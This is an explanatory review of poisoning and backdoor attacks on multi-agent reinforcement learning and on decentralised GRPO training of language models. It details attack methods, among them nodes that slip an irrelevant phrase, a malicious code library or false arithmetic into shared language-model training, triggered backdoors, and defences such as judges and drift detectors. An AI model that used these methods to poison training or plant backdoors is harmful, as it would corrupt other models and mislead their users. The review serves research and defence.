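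### When changing only rewards fails

An attacker who could report any number as a reward would always succeed, for example by reporting −H whenever an agent departs from the target. But a reward of −2 is easy to spot in a game where rewards run from 0 to 1, so Liu and Lai require the average false rewards to stay in that range. Under this restriction, the attacker can fail even in a game with two steps.

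The target is again for both players to defect in every state. From the starting state, mutual defection leads to a poor state with probability 0.9 and to a rich state with probability 0.1. Any other joint action reverses these probabilities. Mutual defection gives each player a reward of 0.2 in the starting state, 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the rich state.

Players who obey expect a total reward of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38. If one player instead cooperates at the first step and both defect at the second, that player can expect 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, even if the attacker cuts its first reward to zero. The advantage comes from the transition to the rich state, which an attacker limited to rewards cannot change. The attacker could cut the reward of 0.9, but the cut would also affect obedient players, who reach the rich state in a tenth of all episodes. The smallest cut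 that works lowers that reward to just under 0.35, which removes about 0.055 per player in an average episode, or 550,000 per player over ten million episodes.

Both counterexamples concern Markov attacks, in which the attacker's changes depend only on the current step, state and actions. The proofs do not cover an attacker who remembers that a player disobeyed and punishes that player later.

Changing only rewards is enough if the true reward for the target is always large enough to leave room for the punishment:

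Rᵢ(s, target) ≥ η + (H − h) · Δ

Here h is the current step, Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game, and η is the margin by which the target should win. An agent that disobeys may reach better states, where it could gain at most Δ at each of the remaining H − h steps. The attacker subtracts this maximum total and η from the agent's reward. In the two-step game Δ is 0.9, so the reward of 0.2 in the starting state is too small for this subtraction. The condition is very demanding in long games. With 100 steps, the rewards in the whole game could differ by little more than 0.01.

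### Why changing both works

Liu and Lai's mixed attack is simpler than either of these. If an agent chooses its target action, the attacker does nothing to that agent. If the agent chooses any other action, the attacker passes the target action to the environment instead and reports a reward of 0 to the agent.

Agents cannot reach better states by disobeying, because the attack replaces their actions so that the environment always receives the target joint action, whatever they choose. The false reward makes disobedience worse at the current step, because the agent gets 0 instead of the true reward for the target. That true reward is at least R_min, the smallest average reward that the target gives any agent in any state, so the attack needs R_min to be above zero. It could not teach the drivers in chicken to crash, for instance, because a crash already gives the minimum reward.

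The attacker doesn't need to know the agents' algorithms, only that they have sublinear regret, meaning that each agent's total shortfall against the best fixed policy grows more slowly than T. Under the mixed attack, the best fixed policy is to obey, and each time an agent disobeys, its regret grows by at least R_min. If its regret is at most Reg(T), it can therefore disobey at most Reg(T)/R_min times on average. Each time, the attacker's changes total at most 2, counting one for the action and up to one for the reward.

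Suppose two agents each have a regret of √T, and R_min is 0.1. Over a million steps, they depart from the target in at most 20,000 of their two million choices, and the attack cost is at most 40,000. An agent that learns well lowers the attack cost because it soon stops trying the actions that seem to give no reward.

The table compares the bounds for m agents. In the first row, g is the smallest amount by which the target beats the joint action that is worse for everyone. (The bounds in that row also require this advantage at each step to be at least as large as the largest advantages at all later steps combined.)

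| The attacker changes | Sufficient condition | Loss at most | Cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Every state has a joint action worse for all | 2m² · Reg(T)/g | 2m³ · Reg(T)/g |
| Rewards | True target rewards leave room for punishment | m · Reg(T)/η | m² · Reg(T)/η |
| Both | True target rewards are above zero | m · Reg(T)/R_min | 2m · Reg(T)/R_min |

The mixed attack requires less tampering in large groups because the attacker interferes only with the agent that doesn't take the action the attacker wants. In the other two attacks, one such agent can lead the attacker to change every agent's rewards or actions.

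An attacker who can replace every action controls what happens in the environment from the first step, before the agents have learned anything. If the attacker also poisons their data, the agents learn to choose the target actions themselves, so the attacker has to replace fewer actions over time. The attacker probably can't stop intervening altogether, though, because agents that still explore would start to receive true rewards for other actions and could unlearn the target actions.

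A black-box attacker must first find a good target policy. For an initial period, it replaces all the agents' actions with actions it wants to test and reports a reward of 1 to every agent, so that no action looks better to them than any other. It then switches to the mixed attack, using the best policy it found. Here the loss is the shortfall in the attacker's own reward. Liu and Lai study agents that use V-learning, in which each agent learns from its own actions and rewards. They prove that if the initial period lasts K^(2/3) of the K episodes, the loss and cost both grow no faster than K^(2/3). For ten million episodes, the initial period is about 46,000, less than half a per cent.

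Liu and Lai tested the attacks on V-learning agents over ten million episodes. In the two-step game, when the target was mutual defection, the cost and loss of the mixed attack grew more slowly than T, while those of the other two attacks grew in proportion to T. All three attacks were efficient when the target was to defect only in the rich state and cooperate elsewhere. In another simulation, three robots with limited batteries collected cans, and the attacker wanted either to maximise the first robot's reward or to minimise the rewards of the other two. The black-box attack did nearly as well as the mixed attack with a known target. These results match the proofs, but the two games have only three and eight states.

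### Poisoning one agent to move the rest

Liu and Lai's attacker can interfere with every agent. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that false rewards to just one agent can move a whole group away from its equilibrium. They study repeated games without states, in which actions are quantities such as a price or an output. Each game has a single Nash equilibrium, and the agents' algorithms would normally converge to it.

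Falsifying one agent's rewards can change the behaviour of another agent whose data are all true. For example, two firms each choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the total output. In equilibrium, both produce 4 and earn 16. An attacker then falsifies the profits that Firm 1 sees, so that its best output always seems to be 1 unit lower than it really is. Firm 1 cuts its output, the price rises, and Firm 2 responds by producing more. They settle at outputs of about 2.67 and 4.67, with actual profits of about 12.4 and 21.8.

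The attacker adds a correction to the false profits so that they equal the true profit at the output it wants Firm 1 to choose. Once Firm 1 settles on that output, the attacker therefore falsifies nothing. Firm 1 could earn about 13.4 by producing 3.67 instead, but whenever it tries this, it sees a profit of only 11.4.

As the agents converge, the falsifications shrink, and Yao and colleagues prove that their total grows more slowly than T. The bound on this total is lower when agents learn faster. It grows like T^(8/9) if the agents' distance from equilibrium shrinks like t^(−1/6), and like T^(5/6) if the distance shrinks like t^(−1/4). Slower learning makes the group more tolerant of corrupted rewards, so designers face a trade-off between speed and robustness.

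The attacker has less control here than in the mixed attack. It needs to know the victim's reward function, and even with further knowledge of the game it can only approximately steer the direction of the shift. The guaranteed shift also shrinks as the group grows, and is proportional to 1/n for n competing firms.

### Shared rewards and shared critics

Firm 2 never receives a false number, so the poison reaches it only through Firm 1's behaviour. Poison can spread more directly in cooperative learning, because the agents often learn from one team reward. If that reward is the sum of individual rewards, adding a false 10 to one agent's reward raises the total by 10, and every agent learns from the false total.

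Many deep-learning methods for teams train the agents together but let each act on its own observations afterwards. During training they have to work out how much each agent contributed to the team reward. Value decomposition does this by building the team's Q-value from a separate Q-value for each agent. In the simplest version, VDN, the team's value is their sum:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Suppose two agents have Q-values of 2 and 3 for their current actions at the last step of an episode. These sum to the true team reward of 5, but an attacker reports a reward of 15. The error is now 10, so with a step size of 0.1, training raises each Q-value by 1. Both agents then overrate their actions, even if the attacker falsified a reward that belonged to only one of them.

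QMIX, a more flexible method, replaces the sum with a neural network in which raising one agent's Q-value can never lower the team's. With the network's weights held fixed, a false bonus still never lowers any agent's Q-value, but it may raise some agents' Q-values much more than others'.

*How much can change in a year?* (2023) notes that MAPPO uses a central critic instead of value decomposition. Each agent adjusts its policy according to how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic predicted. A false reward distorts that comparison immediately and also changes the critic's later predictions, so it can affect updates based on true rewards. MAPPO limits how far a policy can move in one update, which slows the damage from a single huge reward but not from repeated false rewards.

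Independent learners train only on their own experience, so they lack these direct routes. A false reward given to one learner affects the others only by changing how that learner behaves, as with the two firms.

### A planted object for walking robots

*Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2025) describes a way to attack a shared reward without access to the training software. Simulated four-legged robots learn to walk towards a target. At each step a robot earns up to 1 for facing the target and moving at the right speed, plus another 1 for touching the target. The attacker places a cube in the arena. When any robot touches it, every robot in a team of up to ten receives 100, and the cube jumps to another of five positions.

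In an experiment designed by Choi and colleagues, a robot earns as much reward for touching a cube once as for a hundred steps of perfect walking. They expect the robots to stop walking properly and rush for the cube. The experiment compares two learning algorithms, with one robot and with several, but the results table is still blank. Another summary of the same work describes a fleet of taxis and reports that larger teams are easier to attack, because a shared value function spreads each false reward across more updates. That is plausible, but this summary gives no measurements either.

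The cube attack would also be inefficient by Liu and Lai's definition. Each time a robot touches the cube, as the attacker wants, the attacker gives every robot a reward of 100, or 1,000 in total for a team of ten. The total amount of tampering therefore grows in proportion to the number of touches. A reward of 100 is also far above 2, the most a robot can earn in one step without tampering, so capping rewards at 2 would remove most of the incentive to touch the cube. It is also unclear whether rewarding the whole team strengthens the lure, because a robot that was walking properly when a teammate touched the cube also receives 100, which might reinforce its walking.

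### Poisoned training in StarCraft

Wu et al. (2022), a different group from the one behind the offline attacks, attacked cooperative deep learning in *Model and Method* by tampering with how agents pick actions during training. They kept the changes small enough that the other agents could not tell them from ordinary exploration. The attacks disturbed the balance between trying new actions and using what the agents had learned, and team performance fell significantly. One4All, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cite, poisons a cooperative team by manipulating one agent.

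*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also poisons one agent, but it plants a backdoor. One test environment is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft, in which each agent controls one unit. The attacker retrains one member of a trained team with altered observations and rewards. The trigger is a short sequence of movements by an enemy unit near that agent. In one example, the enemy moves back and forth at set distances over five time steps. A player who controls the enemy unit can therefore set off the backdoor without accessing the victim's software.

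The false reward has two parts. For the first, the attacker records the team's play and finds the situation that followed the lowest team reward. The poisoned agent earns more the closer its actions bring its teammates to that situation. The second part rewards it for misleading its teammates into poor actions. Fang and colleagues count only the poisoned agent's influence on its teammates, because their influence on it can weaken or even block an attack.

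Fang and colleagues tested the attack on teams trained with VDN, QMIX and MAPPO in two environments, StarCraft and Pursuit. They report that the attack had a high success rate and that the team's performance changed little when the trigger was absent. Ordinary performance tests would therefore probably not reveal the backdoor.

This supports Yao and colleagues' conclusion that one poisoned agent can be enough, although the mechanism is different. The teammates keep their clean policies and fail because the poisoned agent leads them into bad situations, so the result is not evidence that false rewards spread through a shared critic. It also doesn't test Liu and Lai's bounds, because the success rate of a finished backdoor does not show how cost and loss grow during training, and because the bounds assume sublinear regret, which QMIX does not guarantee.

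## Participants who generate bad training data

An attacker who edits a reward leaves a false record, which a defender could catch by comparing it with the true reward. A participant can avoid this risk by acting badly, because the records of what happened are then accurate. This produces regenerated data, which is training data that an attacker creates by acting or generating outputs rather than by editing existing records.

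Regenerated data do lasting harm because learning from live play is a loop. The agents' current policies determine which situations and outcomes enter the next round of data. The agents update on these data, and their new policies produce the round after that. One bad influence can therefore change what everyone later learns from, even if every record is true. (Language models that train on each other's outputs form a similar loop.)

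### A stag hunt with three saboteurs

Suppose eleven players hunt in random pairs, with one sitting out each round. A player who hunts stag earns 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts hare always earns 3. If a share q of possible partners hunts stag, hunting stag earns 4q on average, so it beats hare only if q is above 75 per cent. At first everyone hunts stag and earns 4.

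Now two players stop hunting stag for good. Each of the other nine has ten possible partners, of whom eight still hunt stag, so stag earns 3.2 on average and remains the better choice. If a third player joins the saboteurs, only seven partners in ten hunt stag, and the average falls to 2.8. The eight honest players learn from their own accurate records that hare pays more, and all switch.

From then on, the data contain no successful stag hunt. A player who tries stag again earns 0 and so learns again to avoid it. Even if the three saboteurs left, no player could restore cooperation alone, because each remaining player would have seven possible partners and would do better hunting stag only if at least six of them did too.

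Two saboteurs may be enough if the honest players explore. If each honest player tries hare in a tenth of its hunts, the share of partners hunting stag falls from 80 to 72 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. Any exploration rate above one in sixteen also brings the share below the threshold.

Most of the usual limits on an attacker do not describe this attack. The attack cost is zero, because nobody changed a reward or replaced another player's action. A corruption fraction does not fit either. With three saboteurs, 27 of the 55 possible pairs include at least one of them, so they take part in about half of the early hunts. After the switch, the 28 honest pairs produce the same hare-hunting records as everyone else. Only a bound on the number of bad participants is informative, and here the outcome depends on whether there are two or three.

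Checking whether the records are true does not expose participants who generate bad training data, because the records accurately describe what they did. A defender would have to examine each participant's behaviour, but in a stag hunt game, a player who cannot hunt stag leaves the same records as a saboteur.

### Controlling only the learner's peer

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls only the learner's peer, the other agent in a two-agent game. The attacker cannot edit rewards or transitions, but the learner's rewards and next states depend on what the peer does, so the learner adapts to the peer's behaviour as part of its environment.

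The peer has a default policy, and the attacker departs from it as little as possible to avoid notice. The attack is the solution to an optimisation problem:

- Minimise the distance between the peer's new policy and its default policy.
- Ensure that the target policy earns the learner more than any alternative, by a margin ι.

The distance is based on the changes in the peer's action probabilities in each state.

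Sometimes no peer policy meets the second condition. In an example from the paper, the peer chooses a or b, and the learner can choose a, choose b or do nothing. The learner earns 1 for matching the peer, a reward r between 0 and 1 for doing nothing, and 0 for a mismatch. By default the peer always chooses a, so the learner's best choice is a. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing.

If the peer chooses a with probability p, the learner earns p on average by choosing a and 1 − p by choosing b. At least one of these averages is 0.5 or more for any p, so the attack is feasible only if r ≥ 0.5 + ι, and the peer has to randomise. With r = 0.7 and ι = 0.1, the smallest change that works lowers p from 1 to 0.6. The probabilities of a and b each change by 0.4, for a total change of 0.8. An attacker who could edit rewards without limit would raise r above 1 instead.

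The prisoner's dilemma is a starker example of the same limitation. An attacker who edits a stored dataset can make cooperation the dominant strategy. A peer can change how often each outcome occurs but not its reward, so it cannot make cooperation dominant in a single round, where defecting yields a higher reward whatever the peer does.

In the one-shot example, one line of algebra is enough to determine whether an attack exists. Determining this is much harder with many states, because the peer's policy affects both the rewards in each state and how often the learner reaches that state. A change that makes the target look better in one state may also lead the learner to other states where the target looks worse.

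Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any attack exists is NP-hard. They translate the logic problem 3-SAT into this question. 3-SAT asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition requires at least one of three given variable settings. An efficient general test for attacks would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently, which would imply P = NP.

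This result offers defenders little reassurance, because it concerns the hardest cases and an attacker needs only one workable attack on one game. An efficient solution also exists for games in which the peer affects the learner's rewards but not which state comes next, provided that the learner keeps visiting every state.

For harder cases, Mohammadi and colleagues use a cautious search. It changes each of the peer's action probabilities by at most 0.01, recomputes how often the learner reaches each state, and repeats. They tested it on two tasks with finite sets of states:

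- **Navigation.** The agents move between nine states, and the learner earns 5 for choosing the same direction as its peer and −5 otherwise, with bonuses in some states. The peer always chooses left by default, and the attacker wants the learner always to choose right.
- **Inventory.** The learner buys stock for a warehouse and the peer controls demand, which is uniformly random by default. The attacker wants the learner to restock to exactly seven items.

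The search found attacks with a lower cost than those produced by a fixed rule for the peer, a version of the search that ignored cost, or a version that took large steps. Attacks became harder when the learner tolerated a larger shortfall from the best policy, or when the attacker controlled only part of the peer's behaviour. In some of these settings, the search found no attack.

Mohammadi and colleagues also trained neural-network attackers in a task where the learner earns more the closer it is to a goal, but the attacker wants it to stop some distance away. On a line, the peer can physically block the learner's path. On a plane, the peer cannot easily block it, but the learner loses reward for being close to the peer. With enough weight on the attack's success, the trained attackers came closer than hard-coded or random ones to making the learner adopt the target behaviour. On the line,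 a peer that just walked to a blocking position deviated from its default behaviour about as little as the trained attacker did.

All of this concerns one learner and one peer. With more learners, the attacker would also have to predict how they respond to each other, as in the stag hunt. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that conflicts between the learners might make the attack easier. The method also works against offline learners if the attacker controls the peer while someone collects the dataset. Comparing the rewards in that dataset with the true rewards would not reveal the attack.

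### False experience in federated learning

In federated reinforcement learning, each agent trains in its own copy of the task, and the agents are linked only by a shared policy. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) shows that one agent's false experience can affect the others through this policy. The attacker controls a few agents and falsifies what they observe during local training, for example by buying a device that takes part in the system and feeding false signals to its sensors. The attacker does not need to know the rules of the environment or see the other agents' data.

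In their main attack, the attacker changes only rewards, and each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current policy to all agents.
2. The corrupted agent acts in its environment, and the attacker records the true rewards.
3. The attacker works out how each reward affects the agent's training objective J, the quantity that training tries to raise. It then shifts the rewards in the direction that lowers J fastest, and the agent trains on the false rewards. Steps 2 and 3 repeat 10 or 50 times.
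4. The agent sends its policy to the server, which averages it with the others.

The shift in step 3 is

false rewards = true rewards − c · g/‖g‖

where g lists how much J changes with each reward, ‖g‖ is the length of that list as a vector, and c is the attacker's budget. If an episode has 100 rewards that matter equally, a budget of 1 lowers each by 0.1 and a budget of 100 lowers each by 10. CartPole, one of the test tasks, pays 1 for every step that a pole stays balanced on a cart. With the larger budget, the corrupted agent could be learning from rewards of around −9. Anyone who saw these rewards would notice, but the server never sees them.

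After step 4, every honest agent starts the next round from the poisoned average and uses it to collect new data. The agents record this data accurately, but they are following a worse policy, which changes the situations they reach. This attack therefore combines edited and regenerated data, because the attacker edits one agent's rewards and the poisoned average then changes the data the other agents collect.

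Some algorithms also train a critic and share it through the server. Against these, the attacker keeps two critics. It trains a public critic on the false rewards and sends it to the server, and it trains a private critic on the true rewards to work out which false rewards will do the most harm. In the experiments, this worked better than using one critic for both purposes.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on standard control tasks, from CartPole to simulated walking robots. With a basic learning algorithm, a single attacker could poison systems of up to four agents on a budget of 1, and a system of 100 agents on a budget of 100. On CartPole with a budget of 1, attackers who made up a fixed proportion of the agents kept succeeding as the system grew from 4 to 100 agents.

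The attack was harder against PPO, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO builds on. It required the large budget and worked only in systems of two or three agents, including the attacker. This may be because PPO, like MAPPO, limits the size of each update. When the attack succeeded, the shared policy earned clearly less reward than that of a clean system of the same size. Ma and colleagues show the losses as learning curves but don't give numerical values.

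The proof is narrower than the experiments, covering only one poisoned agent in one round. It shows that the shared objective falls if, roughly, the false rewards push the shared policy in a harmful direction and the budget is below a limit that shrinks as the number of agents grows.

The experiments also used a server that takes a plain average of the agents' policies, which is the most vulnerable kind. In an average of 100 policies, each agent has only 1 per cent of the weight, but an attacker with a large budget can compensate by sending a much worse policy. Aggregation rules that limit extreme contributions should make this harder, and Ma and colleagues propose weighting agents by credit scores.

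Researchers disagree about how realistic the attack is. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes manipulating environments or rewards as often impractical, and instead considers attacks such as sending fabricated policy updates. That choice is reasonable if the attacker controls the agent's software. But someone who can reach only a sensor, or who owns a device with locked software, may be able to attack only by corrupting the training data. Research on selective tampering continues, for instance in *When to Intervene?* (2026), which studies sparse, state-dependent manipulation.

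### Backdoors assembled from pieces

A backdoored policy can pass ordinary performance tests, but if agents share policies directly, a peer might still find the backdoor by inspecting the policy. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack meant to prevent this by dividing the backdoor among several malicious peers.

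In one example, an honest agent learns the shortest path through a maze, while an attacker trains in a copy where an obstacle blocks that path whenever the player comes near. The attacker therefore learns a detour. When the honest agent merges this policy with its own, it also takes the detour, although its own maze has no obstacle. However, a long detour makes the attacker's policy look suspicious.

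In the cooperative version, one attacker trains with only the left half of the obstacle and another with only the right half. Neither half blocks the path completely, so both attackers learn policies close to the honest one. An agent that merges both policies avoids the whole path. (Strictly speaking, this is ordinary poisoning, because the detour appears without any trigger.)

The general method looks for directions in which states hardly vary during normal play, and places the trigger in those directions. It divides the directions among the attackers, so each attacker's policy responds to only part of the trigger. The agents combine policies by averaging the probabilities of each action, so the combined policy responds to every part.

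Gao and colleagues prove that the merged policy differs from the intended backdoor policy by at most 2LB, where L limits how sharply the policy can change between similar states and B limits the size of the triggered states. This guarantee is weak because their measure of difference can never exceed 2 for two sets of action probabilities, so any two policies satisfy the bound once LB reaches 1. A backdoor that switches behaviour in response to a small trigger requires a large L, so the bound may often be uninformative in the cases that matter.

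The experiments are better evidence. On the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, the assembled backdoor lowered scores about as much as TrojDRL, an earlier attack that plants the whole backdoor at once. The trigger made the paddle miss the ball in Breakout and the submarine dive uncontrollably in Seaquest. Gao and colleagues argue that the pieces are harder to detect than a whole backdoor, but they did not run a detector on either. An agent that tested the merged policy before using it, instead of testing each incoming policy separately, would at least examine the complete backdoor.

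### Detecting and suppressing backdoors

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early method for testing whether an agent has a backdoor. It is designed for two-player competitive games in which the opponent's movements trigger the backdoor. The tester trains an opponent to make the suspect agent lose as much reward as possible. This opponent moves for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, and then stands still for another 50. If the suspect agent collapses while the opponent is still, the movements probably triggered a backdoor.

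Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents of each type. A single search often missed the trigger, and in the hardest game only 11.6 per cent of random starting conditions led to one. If the searches were independent, at least one of 38 would find a trigger 99 per cent of the time. By running many searches in parallel, they classified all the agents correctly.

The method removes a backdoor by replacing the suspect agent's bad responses to the trigger with better ones, then retraining the agent on a mixture of corrected and normal episodes. The repaired agents won at least 3 per cent more often than agents repaired by an earlier method. But the tester needs access to the game and the suspect's rewards, and the search works only if the backdoor makes those rewards fall noticeably.

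Several methods from 2026 look for backdoors while the agent is running. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, check individual steps instead of whole policies or episodes, and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses a planning algorithm to search for triggers without retraining the agent. The most relevant results for teams come from Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*. Their method ignores both rewards and triggers and looks only at how an agent chooses its actions. At each step, it computes a drift score:

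drift = ½ · Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the agent currently gives to action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. (A small constant added to σₖ prevents division by zero.)

Suppose an agent normally advances with probability 0.6, holds its position with probability 0.3 and retreats with probability 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. If these probabilities change to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the drift is about 1.1, while a change to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gives a drift of 112.5. The threshold is the drift that only 5 per cent of steps exceed in clean runs.

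BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five high scores in a row, because clean agents also behave unusually at times. While the high scores continue, it replaces each action with probability one half, using the most common action at the same point in clean runs. In cooperative teams, it combines the agents' scores and can correct the whole team, because one bad agent can ruin everyone's coordination.

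Yu and colleagues tested this on teams trained with QMIX and with COMA, a method that uses a central critic. The MARNet attack had planted a backdoor in these teams that is triggered by a visual texture. The table shows how often the teams won. BIRD and SHINE are earlier defences that reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy.

| Trigger and defence | QMIX | COMA |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no defence | 99.1% | 95.1% |
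| Trigger, no defence | 21.9% | 35.7% |
| Trigger, ordinary retraining | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Trigger, BIRD | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Trigger, SHINE | 98.6% | 88.1% |
| Trigger, BehaviorGuard | 96.9% | 94.2% |

BehaviorGuard recovers nearly all of the lost performance and hardly changes win rates when the trigger is absent. SHINE does slightly better with QMIX. BehaviorGuard's advantage is greater against triggers made up of a sequence of actions, like those in BLAST. Against one such attack on cooperative teams, it recovered about 95 per cent of the lost performance, compared with 84 per cent for SHINE and 82 per cent for BIRD. Three of BehaviorGuard's designers also worked on BLAST, so they knew the attack well.

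Detection was harder in competitive games because a clean agent's behaviour also changes with its opponent. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 per cent of clean episodes, a version close to the single-agent method caught only 45 to 52 per cent of triggered episodes. Adding a measure of how abruptly the distribution of drift scores changes raised this to between 88 and 92 per cent.

BehaviorGuard suppresses a backdoor but does not remove it, so the policy is still dangerous if someone runs it without the guard. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who train their backdoors to keep drift low. They also acknowledge that the clean baseline may need to be recalibrated when opponents or policies change.

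In a team that is still learning, policies change constantly, and the baseline may come from poisoned play. If the baseline for the stag hunt was recorded after the players had switched to hare, the guard would treat a return to stag as an anomaly and might replace it with hare.

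## Poisoned completions in shared training of language models

Language models that train on each other's answers are another case of regenerated data. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A completion is a finished answer to a prompt. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models on maths and programming problems, where a simple program can check the final answer.

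A common method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several completions for the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. GRPO has no critic to predict how well the model should do, so it compares each completion with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of completion i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the advantage. Training makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

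### One number for every token

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If K of n answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the advantages as √((n−K)/K) for the rewarded answers and −√(K/(n−K)) for the others. A single correct answer among four would get an advantage of 1.73. If all four were correct, each would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

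GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer. Suppose one of the two correct answers opens with "All hail to the thief" and then solves the problem properly. The reward function checks only the format and the final answer, so this answer earns 1 without the attacker falsifying any reward, and training reinforces the phrase along with the solution. Nothing offsets this reinforcement because the phrase occurs only in correct answers, whereas much of the effect on ordinary wording cancels because it also appears in wrong answers, where it gets an advantage of −1.

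### Nodes that train on each other's answers

In decentralised GRPO, separate computers, called nodes, share the work of writing completions. Each node sends its completions to the others as plain text and updates its own model on the combined set. Text is much smaller than model parameters or updates, so the nodes do not need fast connections.

Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, trained eight small models in this way. When half of each model's training data came from other nodes, the total reward was 94 per cent higher than without sharing. When three quarters did, the gain was smaller but still large. The team also ran a public demonstration with thousands of nodes. Later papers extend the idea to models of different sizes and families. They include *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Experience Sharing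 in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026).

Shared training is multi-agent learning in the sense that many nodes learn and each depends on data from the others. But the nodes are not playing a game, because whether an answer to a maths problem is correct does not depend on what the other nodes write. An attacker therefore has no equilibrium to falsify. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish their setting from ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to act together.

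### Four attacks that keep the answer correct

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes the first attacks on decentralised GRPO. It considers two ways of dividing the work. In the vertical set-up, each node picks its own prompts and writes the whole group of completions for each. In the horizontal set-up, all nodes answer the same prompts and each contributes part of every group.

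The main experiments used four nodes, one of them malicious, so a quarter of the completions came from the attacker. The models were 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and each prompt had 12 completions. The table shows averages over five runs of 100 iterations, and its last two columns cover the defences described below.

| What the attacker adds | Set-up | Effect on honest models | Probability check | Judge |
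|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Horizontal | Nearly 100% of completions include it within 40 iterations | Stops it | Stops it |
| A malicious code library | Horizontal | Over 50% use it | Stops it | Stops it |
| False arithmetic (2 + 2 = 5) | Vertical | About 90% repeat it | Fails | Works after about 50 iterations |
| Needless length | Vertical | Completions more than double in length | Fails | Fails |

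In the arithmetic attack, the malicious node writes 2 × 2 = 5 in one step but uses 4 in the steps that follow, so its final answer is still correct. The honest models sometimes carried the 5 into their final answers, and they did much worse on new problems that involved 2 + 2 or 2 × 2. The code library does only basic arithmetic during training, but its owner could add harmful functions after someone deploys the model. For the length attack, the malicious node samples 80 answers to each question and submits the longest of those with the highest reward.

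The attack is most effective when a moderate share of the answers in each group is poisoned. If a share p of the answers are poisoned and correct and all the others are wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1−p)/p). Multiplying by p gives their combined effect, √(p(1−p)), which peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5 and is still 0.4 when p = 0.2. In the vertical set-up, the attacker controls the whole group, so Blagoev and colleagues recommend making half of it poisoned answers and the other half gibberish. If every answer were poisoned and correct, each would have an advantage of zero, and the honest models would learn nothing from the group.

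In the horizontal set-up, the attack weakens as the honest models improve. In a group of 12 answers with three poisoned, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73 if all nine honest answers are wrong, 0.58 if six are right, and 0 if all are right. Horizontal attacks also failed when the share of malicious nodes was very low, but the vertical arithmetic attack remained almost as effective. Most attacks took longer to work on models with 3 billion parameters, which are better at the tasks.

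Withholding the correct answers from the nodes did not help, because the attacker had its own model solve each problem several times and took the most common result as correct. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model also gave little protection, and it slowed honest learning.

### Two checks on a single answer

The first defence Blagoev and colleagues propose is a probability check, which requires all nodes to run the same model. In the experiments, an honest model always chooses each token from its 50 most probable tokens, so a node can run its own model over an incoming answer and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50. This stops the phrase and the library, which the model would be very unlikely to write. It fails against needless length because the model itself wrote those answers. It also misses most of the false arithmetic, since 5 is a fairly plausible token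 after "2 + 2 =". Gensyn, the company where two of the paper's authors work, puts the detection rate for false arithmetic at about 20 per cent in *Hail to the Thief*, a blog post about the paper.

The other defence is a separate language model that acts as a judge and also works when the nodes run different models. It reads each answer, writes a criticism and then accepts or rejects the answer. The node multiplies the answer's reward by 1 if the judge accepts it and by 0 if not. Blagoev and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and compared it with other judges:

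| Judge | Accepts false arithmetic | Accepts the phrase | Accepts honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, without a written criticism | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The largest judge often missed the phrase, perhaps because it focused on the mathematics. The paper reports that the judge completely stopped the library attack on code, but Gensyn's post says the team did not use the judge successfully on code.

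Each defence amounts to a binary trust score for a single record. The probability check bases the score on agreement with the receiving node's own model, and the judge bases it on content. Neither keeps a history of the sender, as a trust score for sources would, so even if a node's last hundred answers were all rejected, its next one is assessed without regard to them.

Setting a reward to zero is also harsher than ignoring the answer. If the judge rejects the first answer in the example with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the rewards become 0, 1, 0 and 0, and that answer's advantage falls from +1 to −0.58. The honest models then learn to avoid everything in it. This helps against poison, but the 14-billion-parameter judge rejects a quarter of good solutions, and the models would learn to avoid those too.

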